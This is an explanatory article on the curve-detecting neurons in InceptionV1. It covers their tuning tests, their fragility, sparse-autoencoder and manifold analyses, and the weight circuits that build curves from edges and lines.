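These controls rule out several explanations for the response other than shape. A filled shape has a single boundary, whereas a drawn line has two close together, so a neuron that detected only thin lines would respond to the outline but not to the filled shape. A neuron that detected the metallic rims of clocks would not respond to a plain arc in another colour. However, the controls don't rule out a neuron that responds to any line at the right orientation, or to any corner, because lines and corners can also have any colour or fill.

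The neuron's invariance to colour is approximate. A curve doesn't need a particular colour to excite it, but Olah and colleagues confirm the slight preference for contrasting colours that the feature visualisations suggested.

Real V4 neurons are often sensitive to fill. In *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes in primate visual area*, Popovkina (2017) found that most of the V4 neurons she studied responded differently to filled and unfilled shapes. In a 2026 master's thesis, *Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, 69 of 154 neurons met the criteria for selectivity to the type of fill. About 74% of these had similar shape preferences in at least one pair of fill types, while 26% had no significant consistency between any pair.

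In this respect, the curve detectors seem simpler than the biological neurons that inspired the experiment. It is hard to know how much simpler, because the OpenAI group showed its results as heatmaps and did not calculate a comparable measure of selectivity.

### From angles to curves

Because the detectors tolerate different radii and respond partially to straight edges, they might respond to almost any shape with roughly the right orientation. The researchers could not draw every shape, so they used angles as a test case. An angle can face the same way as a curve and bend by a similar amount, but it consists of two straight arms and a corner.

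When the researchers varied the orientation and sharpness of angles, the heatmap showed two separate lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Along each line, one arm of the angle aligned with part of the neuron's preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the lines met and both arms matched at once.

A little geometry shows where the two lines should meet. Let φ be the direction in which the angle points and α the amount by which it bends, so that α = 0 is a straight line. One arm then faces the direction φ + α/2 and the other φ − α/2. Suppose that the two halves of the preferred curve face, on average, the directions φ₀ + δ and φ₀ − δ. The arms match their halves when

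φ + α/2 = φ₀ + δ  and  φ − α/2 = φ₀ − δ

Each equation is a line on the heatmap, and the two lines cross only where φ = φ₀ and α = 2δ. The angle at that point faces the same way as the curve and bends by a similar amount. A neuron that detected straight lines at a single orientation would also produce two lines on the heatmap, one for each arm of the angle, but they would cross at α = 0, where the angle is a straight line. The group found that the curve detector's lines instead cross at the angle most similar to a curve.

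For 60 pixels of arc at a radius of 60, δ is about 14 degrees, so the best angle bends by about 29 degrees. If the arms of this angle run from the arc's midpoint to its ends, they stay within two pixels of the arc. A neuron that responds strongly to the angle is therefore responding to nearly the same shape as the arc.

The heatmap also contained weaker activations, which the group attributes to angles with one arm in the right place and the other, inhibitory arm facing outwards instead of inwards.

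The experiment is strong evidence against the description "any corner", since a general corner detector would not need the arms to match parts of a curve. It is weaker evidence against "any line at this orientation", because a single well-placed arm does excite the neuron somewhat. Pasupathy notes that another laboratory studied V2, the monkey visual area before V4, and found that neurons selective for angles responded about as strongly to one or both of the component lines alone as to the whole angle. The curve detectors respond more strongly when both arms fit, so in this respect they are more like the V4 neurons.

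The group then drew a series of shapes in which the corner of an angle gradually rounded into a smooth arc. The strongest activation increased at each step, and the space between the two lines on the heatmap filled in until the heatmap showed the triangle that curves produce.

The response rises steadily as the corner becomes a curve, so detecting angles is unlikely to be a second, separate function of the neuron. If it were, the response should have its own peak at sharp corners and fall as the corner disappeared. The result also rules out a neuron that responds best to two straight arms and still responds when the corner between them is somewhat rounded. It is consistent with Olah and colleagues' summary that the neurons do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

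The results of all these tests are consistent with the neuron adding up short pieces of edge, each with the right tilt in the right place. A smooth curve consists of such pieces, so this is better understood as an explanation of how the neuron might detect curves than as an alternative to curve detection. Checking whether the explanation is correct requires examining the weights. The tests also don't show whether the neurons respond to some quite different shape that the group didn't include, such as a wavy line or a repeating texture.

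### Small changes that have large effects

Thin streaks of high and low activation run through the triangles in the heatmaps, so two drawings that look almost identical can produce activations several standard deviations apart. The researchers concluded that the curve detectors are fragile. They saw the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1, the network's second layer.

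These jumps appeared when the group varied only two properties. The group expected worse cases among all the possible changes to the pixels, and proposed studying adversarial attacks on single neurons. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that alters a network's output as much as possible. Early layers would be convenient for this, because researchers could trace the effect back through the whole circuit to the image.

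A change that looks tiny to a person may not be tiny when measured in pixels. If a 60-pixel arc turns by one degree about its middle, its ends move by only half a pixel. Researchers who study adversarial attacks often measure a change by squaring the difference in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding the squares and taking the square root. On this measure, turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, and turning a sharp 60-pixel boundary between black and white by one degree is a change of about 4.

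This fragility is a problem for the claim of generality, which would fail if a moderate change of radius stopped the neuron from firing. Losing a few standard deviations of activation still leaves a strong response near the centre of the triangle, where activations can exceed 20 standard deviations, but could stop the neuron from firing near the edges, where activations are much lower. The streaks also appear when the experimenter changes orientation and radius, the properties the neuron is supposed to track, so knowing both is not enough to predict the activation accurately, even for a simple drawing.

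The streaks leave the overall triangle intact, though, and generality concerns the range of curves that excite the neuron. Physiologists also describe neurons as selective for curves on much coarser evidence. The first V4 experiment used directions 45 degrees apart and three levels of sharpness, so it would have missed any such streaks in V4 neurons.

Other experiments have found that small changes to an image can strongly affect real neurons. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, studied 21 recording sites in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the shape pathway. They optimised small changes to photographs and measured the effects in standard deviations of each site's normal response. In a standard ResNet-50, the same kind of change shifted the responses of neurons just before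 the classifier by more than ten standard deviations on average. Responses at the monkey sites shifted about a tenth as much, but a change of 4.0 on the pixel measure, about the size of the one-degree turn, was enough on average to make a site respond as strongly to images from its least preferred category as to images from its most preferred one.

The comparison with biology is only a partial defense of the claim, however. Guo and colleagues conclude that a neuron's selectivity for a category is "not a locally stable functional property", and that calling neurons "object detectors" is not sufficient for understanding high-level vision. On that view, physiologists' descriptions of their neurons need qualifying too. The two kinds of fragility also aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues searched for the most damaging change they could find, while the OpenAI group came across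 the streaks on an ordinary grid of drawings.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used image networks to predict how human brain regions respond to photographs. Imperceptible targeted changes to the photographs could shift the predictions drastically, while randomly shuffled versions of the same changes had little or no effect. Predictions based on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were about as accurate, but shifted much less. Some fragility therefore seems to come from ordinary training, and shape recognition may not require it. If so, curve detectors in a network trained to resist attacks should produce heatmaps with fewer streaks.

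The evidence supports the claim that the neurons usually respond to curves, but it does not guarantee that they respond to every individual curve. Redrawing each arc a pixel or two away in several directions and averaging the results would help show what causes the streaks. If the streaks disappear, they depend mainly on exactly how an arc falls on the pixel grid. If they remain, the neuron's response to orientation and radius is itself irregular, and a smooth triangle only approximates it.

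## How the detectors divide up the orientations, and the gaps between them

To form a family, the ten curve detectors must detect the same thing at different orientations and together cover every orientation. Even detailed results for 3b:379 can't show this, because it is only one of the ten. The OpenAI group tested it by rotating images and recording all ten neurons at once.

### Rotating a curve past all ten neurons

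The researchers took images that strongly excite one curve detector, gradually rotated them, and plotted the activations of all ten neurons on the same axes. They called the result a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's activation forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the image turns away from that orientation, the neuron's activation falls and a neighbour's rises.

If neuron A prefers the orientation φ_A and neuron B prefers φ_B, an image that excites A should excite B after a turn of φ_B − φ_A. The researchers chose the images for their effect on A alone, so if B detected something else, there would be no reason to expect it to respond to them at just that angle. B's response at that angle is therefore good evidence that the two neurons detect the same thing, but weaker evidence that this thing is a curve, because everything else in a photograph turns with the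 curve. The tests with drawn curves address this problem.

A simple formula for the bump is useful for working out what the neurons' spacing implies:

aᵢ(θ) = s · exp(−(θ − φᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the orientation of the curve, φᵢ is the orientation that neuron i prefers, σ is the width of the bump, and s is the activation at its peak. Ten evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart. With an assumed width of 20 degrees, a neuron would reach 67% of its peak for a curve 18 degrees off, 20% for one 36 degrees off and 8% for one 45 degrees off. The 8% figure roughly fits the photographs, where some curves about 45 degrees off left 3b:379 near its threshold. A curve halfway between two neighbours would be 18 degrees from each and excite both to 67% of their peak, so ten evenly spaced neurons would cover the circle without a serious weak spot.

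### Two large gaps

Nick Cammarata devised a compact version of the plot, the radial tuning curve, which wraps the orientation axis into a circle. Direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn curve, and distance gives the activation. A neuron with one preferred orientation appears as a single petal, which is longer if the neuron responds more strongly and narrower if it is more selective. Early curve neurons, in the layers before mixed3b, also have a small petal on the opposite side (their echo), but the ten curve detectors do not.

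The ten neurons are unevenly spaced in orientation, so their petals leave two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom.

If one of ten evenly spaced neurons were missing, its neighbours would be 72 degrees apart. With the idealised bumps, a curve midway between them would excite each at only 20% of its peak. Gaps should affect shallow curves most. A 60-pixel arc with a radius of 30 pixels turns through 115 degrees, so it would include the preferred orientation of at least one neighbour wherever it fell in the gap. An arc of the same length with a radius of 240 pixels turns through only 14 degrees and could easily miss both.

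In 2020 the OpenAI group partly explained the gaps by pointing to "double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. These neurons help fill the gaps, but the group did not count them among the ten curve detectors.

A double curve neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of its two orientations is present, but later layers could distinguish them by combining it with the activations of other neurons. For example, if a double curve neuron responds at 100 and 250 degrees, and two ordinary curve detectors prefer 70 and 130 degrees, then a curve at 100 degrees excites the double curve neuron strongly and the two detectors weakly. A curve at 250 degrees excites only the double curve neuron of the three.

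The ten neurons may each have a single function, but the group's definition excludes neurons that respond at two orientations, and some of those apparently help detect curves too. The ten are therefore the cleanest part of the layer's system for detecting curves rather than a representative sample.

### The search for the missing detectors

If patterns across several neurons represent the missing orientations, a method that looks for patterns should find them. Gorton tried this with sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activations x of a layer at one position as

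x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that pattern in x. The vector b is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a sparsity penalty, which is a coefficient λ times the total strength of the features. The penalty favours approximations with little total feature activation, which in practice means few features are active at a time.

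She trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers from conv2d0 to mixed3b, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. Training ran for 5 billion activations. For mixed3b she used only the 5×5 branch and allowed eight features for each of its 96 neurons, or 768 in all.

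In tests with drawn curves, some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no single neuron covered, filling several of the gaps in the radial plot.

The sparse autoencoder also split a double curve neuron, 359 (sometimes numbered 349 in the first version of the paper), into three main features. Two each responded to a curve at one of the neuron's two orientations, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method. She trained two more sparse autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties, and as the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell while those of the two single-curve features grew.

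One would expect this trend if the network stores two separate curves and the remainder is an artifact. The trend doesn't prove this, because raising the penalty changes only the sparse autoencoder, not the network. A strong enough penalty might also split something that the network processes as a unit. It would be useful to test whether later layers process the two curves differently.

Neurons that appear to have a single meaning can also split into more than one feature. Neuron 3b:376 detects boundaries and responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton's method divided it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same orientation.

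Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it presents examples she believes are typical, without a systematic count. It also covers only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. When she later trained sparse autoencoders on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the earlier finding about branch specialisation. Still, her original 768 features must have missed whatever the other branches contribute.

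The family claim therefore holds in a weaker form than the OpenAI group stated. As a curve rotates, one neuron's response falls while the next one's rises, which is good evidence that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different orientations. But if Gorton is right that curves at some orientations activate no neuron, the ten do not cover every orientation, and the claim as the group stated it is false. The claim does seem to hold for the layer as a whole if combinations of neurons count as detectors.

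### Ten features or one circular variable

If combinations count as curve detectors, the number of detectors becomes unclear. A sparse autoencoder might find 15 or 30 depending on its size, and orientation itself gives no reason to prefer either number.

Gorton's next paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), made the relationship between orientations part of the method. Gorton recorded mixed3b's activations for 32 versions of each photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images. The crosscoder received only the activations for the original photograph and had to predict those for all 32 versions. Each feature therefore had one activation pattern per version, and comparing these patterns revealed the feature's symmetry. The patterns for a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those for a line feature matched after half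 a turn.

The features also clustered into families, such as curves and boundaries, more distinctly than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is partly because she counted two features as similar if any rotation or reflection made them match. The symmetries of individual features do not depend on this measure of similarity.

The same paper mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, citing a post by Gorton on the social network X. A feature manifold is a continuous family of activation patterns in which position within the family represents a value. For curves, the value is orientation and the family is a closed loop, so rotating a curve through a full turn brings the activations back to where they started.

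The idealised bumps show how two neurons can represent every orientation between them. Take one neuron that prefers φ₁ and another that prefers φ₂, and let their activations be a₁ and a₂. Dividing one formula by the other cancels the peak activation s, and solving for θ gives

θ = (φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − σ² · ln(a₁/a₂) / (φ₂ − φ₁)

Suppose the neurons prefer 0 and 36 degrees and fire at 83.5% and 48.7% of their peak. With σ at 20 degrees, the formula gives an orientation of 12 degrees. A fainter curve that halves both activations gives the same answer, so we can calculate the orientation from the ratio of the activations and judge the strength of the curve from their size.

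One can describe these activations exactly either as two partly present features, a curve at 0 degrees and a curve at 36 degrees, or as a single variable with the value 12 degrees.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discusses how to choose between descriptions like these. He suggests continuity as a sign of a true multidimensional feature. For example, if a language model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour one continuous variable over seven separate days. He adds that any single point on a manifold, at varying intensity, behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many such points and none is privileged. It is a separate question whether some set of directions is an especially natural way to describe the manifold.

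Any set of neurons with smooth, overlapping response curves will trace a continuous loop as an image rotates. The disagreement is over whether the orientations that the ten curve neurons prefer are special places on that loop, which continuity alone can't settle. One reason to think they are is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It cuts off a neuron's response at particular orientations, and it does nothing comparable to an arbitrary direction between two neurons. This argument doesn't apply to features from a sparse autoencoder, because their directions come from a second network trained afterwards.

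The two descriptions fit together well in a study of a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can break the line at the right place. They found ten features, each active over a certain range of counts, and compared them to curve detectors. They also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. The researchers treat the two descriptions as equivalent here, but they think that describing a continuous variable through many separate features makes the explanation needlessly complicated. However, they began with the separate features, and the geometric approach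 is easy to apply only when researchers already know which variable to look for.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a circle

If the curves form a loop, the number of curve features that a sparse autoencoder finds may depend more on the autoencoder than on InceptionV1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle, where there are no separate features to find. With 4, 8 or 24 features available, each feature covered a section of the circle, and the training loss kept falling slightly as the sections got smaller. A new feature in one of the gaps therefore shows that the layer carries information about curves at that orientation, but not that the network has a distinct detector there.

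But when the points also varied in strength, as real features do, the sparse autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension, which would mean about four for a flat circle. Gorton had found more curve features than that, so the curves may be separate features, or the loop may bend through more than two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues were unsure how a loop that ripples through many dimensions would affect their result.

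They also examined mixed3b itself, using a sparse autoencoder with 7,680 features. A substantial fraction of these features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature, as they would if they formed finely divided loops. But the training method does little to discourage duplicates, so they left open whether the features were duplicates or parts of such loops.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to represent a manifold. A small fixed group of features can span the space containing all of it, or many features can each cover a small part. In experiments on artificial data and a language model, sparse autoencoders often produced an irregular mixture of the two, with several redundant features in some places. This would explain why researchers who inspect features one at a time rarely notice a manifold. It could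 also explain why repeated training runs give different features, since a loop can be divided in many equally good ways.

### A direct test on the curve detectors

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the circular reading on InceptionV1 in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. The overall size of a block's activity indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the pattern within the block indicates which version of it. This method can represent a whole loop in one block if the data favour it.

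When Fel and colleagues rotated drawn curves through 360 degrees, a single block stayed active at every orientation. They conclude that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous manifold.

They then examined the shape of the loop. Any closed loop is a sum of simple periodic components, called harmonics:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (u_k cos kθ + v_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m(θ) is the block's contribution for a curve at orientation θ, m₀ is its average, and u_k and v_k are fixed vectors. The first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees and on its own would trace a flat circle or ellipse. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block.

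Harmonics can describe any response, including noise, so the researchers ran a control. They gave the same block an input with only the first harmonic plus a matching amount of random noise. The second and third harmonics then received about 0.04% each, so noise can't explain the real values.

They did not run a control for separate detectors, but the bell-shaped bumps can serve as one. For any number of bumps with equal height and width, however they are spaced, the share of variation in harmonic k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²), with σ in radians. The last row of the table uses the 20-degree width assumed earlier.

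| Share of variation | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to drawn curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Response of the single block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate bell-shaped detectors (calculated) | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The calculated shares are close to those in the network's raw response. The higher harmonics are real, as Fel and colleagues say, but a row of separate curve detectors with bumps of about this width would produce nearly the same ones. The harmonics therefore aren't evidence for a circular variable over separate detectors. The 2026 version of the character-counting paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, similarly shows that a circle of directions spreads over several harmonics when each direction resembles its neighbours but is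 perpendicular to those farther away.

The block's size is another reason for caution. Fel and colleagues gave it 16 dimensions to see how many it would use, which is enough for each of the ten neurons to have its own. A block that covers every orientation could simply be the ten detectors and a few double curve neurons grouped together. Still, training grouped them although nothing specified that they belonged together, which suggests that they work as a group.

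Fel and colleagues also argue that dividing the loop among many features is an artifact of the method. A sparse autoencoder is penalized for each active direction, so it does best when each direction covers a small stretch of the loop. This convincingly explains why Gorton found so many curve features. Fel and colleagues extend the explanation to the ten neurons, but it is weaker there because those neurons formed while InceptionV1 was learning to classify photographs, with no sparsity penalty of this kind. Their division of the orientations is therefore a fact about the network and needs some other explanation.

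Interventions would be better evidence about which description matches what the network does. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of Claude's activations that represents the character count with the average for a different count, and Claude's line breaks changed accordingly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved activations around a circle that a language model uses for modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks and calendars), and the model's answers changed predictably. The equivalent test in InceptionV1 would move the activations in mixed3b along the loop to an orientation inside one of the gaps, then check whether later neurons respond as they do to a real curve at that orientation. The curve experiments by Fel and colleagues measured responses without intervening in this way.

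The OpenAI group's description of 3b:379's tuning would still hold after a successful intervention, but the intervention would change how much of the explanation that description provides. If the ten neurons are separate features, each is a natural unit, and a list of their preferred orientations describes most of what the layer detects about curves, apart from the gaps. If they are samples of a circular variable, the unit is the whole group, the number ten is incidental, and the gaps are orientations that are thinly sampled. A double curve neuron is then no longer an exception, because it is another measurement that narrows down the orientation when combined with others.

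The evidence so far favours explaining how the layer represents orientation in terms of the group of detectors, mainly because representing orientations in the gaps requires combinations of neurons. The individual neurons still aren't arbitrary, because each has its own incoming weights and ReLU. An account of how the network computes a curve's orientation therefore has to cover each one.

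## How the weights build a curve detector from edges and lines

The OpenAI group traced the weights from the ten curve detectors back to the pixels to test whether the detectors add up short pieces of edge, as the drawings suggested. They found much the same step at several layers. Neurons that detect a small, simple shape have positive weights to a neuron in the next layer wherever the small shape lies along the outline of the larger shape that neuron detects.

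The group began with one neuron and used a form of feature visualisation to picture what its largest weights from earlier layers favoured. It repeated this for the earlier neurons and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families with similar functions. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) treats the result as a kind of explanation common in biology and neuroscience, in which researchers divide a system into parts, work out what each part does and show how the parts together produce the system's behaviour. Such an explanation depends on choosing the right parts. The group suspected that some of its families were real groupings in the network, but described many others as categories of convenience.

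| Layer | Neurons on the path to the curve detectors | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | pixels |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabors | Gabor filters with similar orientations |
| conv2d2 | lines, concentric curves, combed edges | complex Gabors at neighbouring positions |
| mixed3a | lines, early curves | smaller lines and curves |
| mixed3b | the ten curve detectors | early curves and lines |

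### From edges to lines

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the neurons in conv2d0 fall into two categories: those that respond to lines and those that respond to contrasting colours, both in various orientations. Most of the first category are Gabor filters. In an ideal Gabor filter, the weight at the pixel (x, y), measured from the centre, is

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ), where u = x cos θ + y sin θ

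The cosine produces stripes of positive and negative weights. The angle θ sets their direction, λ sets their spacing, and ψ sets their sideways position. The exponential makes the stripes fade with distance from the centre, over a range set by s. The neuron fires when an edge runs along the stripes with its bright side on positive weights.

InceptionV1's filters are messier than the formula. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found cleaner filters in a later version of the network. They think this is probably because that version used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and helps error signals reach the first layers.

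Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights, which the formula produces if ψ changes by half a cycle. If an edge gives one filter a pre-activation of 8, it gives the other −8, and the ReLU turns these into activations of 8 and 0. If the bright and dark sides swap, the activations become 0 and 8. A neuron in conv2d1 that adds the two gets the same total either way, because

max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

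The group calls such neurons complex Gabors. Later shape neurons that take input from them therefore respond similarly to a dark curve on a light background and a light curve on a dark one. This probably explains much of the curve detectors' insensitivity to brightness. Complex Gabors also combine filters with slightly different orientations and still respond when an edge shifts slightly.

The neurons in conv2d2 have 3×3 windows, so they can combine edges at different positions. A row of edges with the same tilt makes a line, and a row whose tilt changes gradually makes a small curve. In the group's summary of the circuit, rough "proto-lines" come between the Gabor filters and the finished lines. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 are line detectors. They still fire moderately for a partial match, such as a small curve that touches the preferred line. According to the credits of *Curve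 Circuits*, Cammarata studied the line families in detail and found a type he called cliff lines.

Line detectors also use colour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues show that a horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that respond to a change of colour across a horizontal boundary, whatever the colours are, and negative weights from neurons that respond to a change across a vertical boundary. A line therefore excites the detector more if its two sides differ in colour, and less if the colour changes partway along it. This may well be why curve detectors slightly prefer contrasting colours, since line detectors are among their main inputs.

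### Early curves and their echoes

Two families of neurons in conv2d2 already respond to curves. Concentric curve neurons respond most strongly to several small nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. The group thinks they help later curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. This is plausible because a neuron with input from nested arcs gets some excitation whichever arc is present. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out from it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and later curve detectors use them as inputs.

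Mixed3a contains early curve detectors that lack the concentric pattern. They resemble the ten curve detectors in mixed3b in many ways, but differ in their echoes, which are weak responses to curves facing the opposite way. For example, an early curve detector that responds most strongly to arches also fires weakly for bowls.

Echoes are hard to avoid in a small receptive field because an arch and a bowl that touch at their midpoints have the same direction there and separate only towards their ends. For curves with a radius of 60 pixels, the ends are about 1.5 pixels apart in the largest receptive field in conv2d2, 16 pixels apart in the largest in mixed3a, and 42 pixels apart in that of a curve detector. The neurons in conv2d2 prefer tighter curves, which separate faster, but a larger receptive field always makes the two shapes easier to tell apart.

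A larger receptive field would give the ten detectors information that helps them avoid echoes, but the weights still have to use it. The negative weights from early curves with the opposite orientation could do this.

### Reading weights through the bottleneck

The branch that contains the curve detectors first applies a 1×1 convolution, which reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32, and then a 5×5 convolution, which produces the branch's 96 neurons. The narrow step, called a bottleneck, reduces the number of weights from 614,400 to about 85,000, but it means no weight connects an early curve directly to a curve detector.

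To get around this, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights. If A[i,k] is the weight from neuron i in mixed3a to bottleneck channel k, and B[dx,dy,k,j] is the weight from that channel to curve detector j at the offset (dx,dy), then the effective weight is

W[dx,dy,i,j] = Σₖ A[i,k] · B[dx,dy,k,j]

For each pair of neurons this gives a 5×5 grid of numbers, one for each position at which the earlier neuron can fire.

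Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call these expanded weights and skip the bottleneck channels because each has to carry a lot of information and is often polysemantic. They compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with weights as the machine instructions and neurons as unnamed variables. A feature visualisation serves as a readable variable name. Without one, a person can't interpret the grid of 25 numbers between channel 81 and channel 379.

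Each curve detector has 6,400 effective weights, a 5×5 grid for each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. These weights can't vary independently, because every grid is a weighted sum of the same 32 grids, one for each bottleneck channel. The 96 neurons in the branch also share those channels, so the weights of one neuron constrain those of the others.

### What the missing ReLU can hide

Multiplying the weights ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions. The actual pre-activation of a curve detector is

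zⱼ = bⱼ + Σ B[dx,dy,k,j] · max(0, cₖ + Σᵢ A[i,k] · aᵢ[dx,dy])

where the outer sum runs over offsets and bottleneck channels, aᵢ[dx,dy] is the activation of neuron i at that offset, and cₖ is the bias of channel k. As long as a bottleneck channel is firing, the effective weights describe its influence correctly. When the channel is silent, its contribution is zero, but the effective weights still count it.

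Effective weights can make inhibition look stronger than it is. Suppose an early curve excites a channel with a weight of 1, the opposite early curve inhibits it with a weight of −1, and the channel excites the detector with a weight of 2. The effective weights are then 2 and −2. If the early curve fires at 10 and its opposite at 4, the channel reaches 6 and adds 12 to the detector's pre-activation, which matches the effective weights. If the opposite curve instead fires at 30, the effective weights give −40, but the channel's activation stops at 0, so it adds nothing. Inhibiting a channel that excites the detector can remove that excitation but can't lower the detector's pre-activation any further.

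Multiplied weights can also hide a strong influence. Voss and colleagues give the example of 3b:345, which responds to object boundaries. Its inputs include neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and it responds whichever side the detail is on. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 excites some of these inputs and inhibits others. Multiplying the weights across both steps cancels the two effects, so neuron 89 seems to have almost no influence on 3b:345, though it can have a large one depending on the rest of the image. This example crosses a full layer instead of a bottleneck, but a ReLU causes the error in both cases.

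There is separate evidence that the main inhibition in the curve detectors is real. In photographs, curves facing the wrong way drove the pre-activation of 3b:379 far below zero. The group recorded those values from the working network, with every ReLU in place, so some inhibition must pass through channels that are firing. Individual negative numbers in a grid could still be inaccurate. Voss and colleagues suggest computing one neuron's influence on another for a particular image, which counts only the channels active for that image, or finding the largest influence any image could produce.

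### Positive weights along the curve, negative weights for its opposite

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form a curve of that orientation, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later detector is therefore most excited when the early detector fires at every point along the larger curve. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

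When the two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger towards one end. We would expect this if each input counts most where it matches the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at a point and has the same direction there. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a are 8 pixels apart, so the centres of a 5×5 grid span 32 pixels. Over that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns through about 31 degrees. The two ends therefore tilt about 15 degrees in opposite directions from the middle, and an early curve tuned to one of those tilts should matter more at that end.

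The same arc bends away from a straight line by only about 2 pixels at the ends of the grid, a quarter of the distance between neighboring positions. The network therefore has to distinguish curved lines from straight ones mostly by which early neurons fire, particularly whether they prefer arches or bowls, rather than by where they fire. Straight edges also partially excite the early curve neurons, so they partially excite the detectors.

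The rule also explains the responses to drawn angles, because a single well-placed arm excites about half of the inputs and rounding the corner excites more. It accounts for the broad shape of the response better than for its details, since it does not predict the thin streaks in the heatmaps.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a similar sequence in a network with a very different design.

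The 2025 paper studied a vision transformer, which combines information from different parts of an image through learned attention instead of small fixed windows. In this model, colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines combine into a curve detector, and curves and lines combine into a more complex curve detector for the upper half of a round shape. This suggests that the sequence is a natural way to detect curves rather than a peculiarity of InceptionV1's layers.

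### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector for arches has just two inputs, an early curve that prefers arches and one that prefers bowls. These are the effective weights:

```
from the early arch neuron      from the early bowl neuron

 0  -1  -1  -1   0               0   0   0   0   0
 0   2   3   2   0               0  -1  -2  -1   0
 2  -1  -1  -1   2              -1   0   0   0  -1
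 0   0   0   0   0               0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0               0   0   0   0   0
```

Each early neuron fires at 10 for its preferred curve, 4 for a straight line, and 2 for the opposite curve. The response to the opposite curve is called an echo. The detector's bias is −5.

An arch passes through the five positions that have positive weights in the left grid. These weights add up to 11, and the early arch neuron fires at 10 in each position, so it contributes 110. The early bowl neuron fires at 2 in the same positions, where its weights add up to −6, so it contributes −12. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 93.

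A straight line runs along the second row, where the weights add up to 7 and −4. A bowl touches the top of the arch's path and curves upwards, so it passes through the middle three positions of the second row and the two upper corners. Its weights also add up to 7 and −4, so only the early neurons' activations distinguish it from the line.

| Shape | From the early arch neuron | From the early bowl neuron | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
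|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve (arch) | 11 × 10 = 110 | −6 × 2 = −12 | −5 | 93 | 93 |
| Straight line | 7 × 4 = 28 | −4 × 4 = −16 | −5 | 7 | 7 |
| Opposite curve (bowl) | 7 × 2 = 14 | −4 × 10 = −40 | −5 | −31 | 0 |

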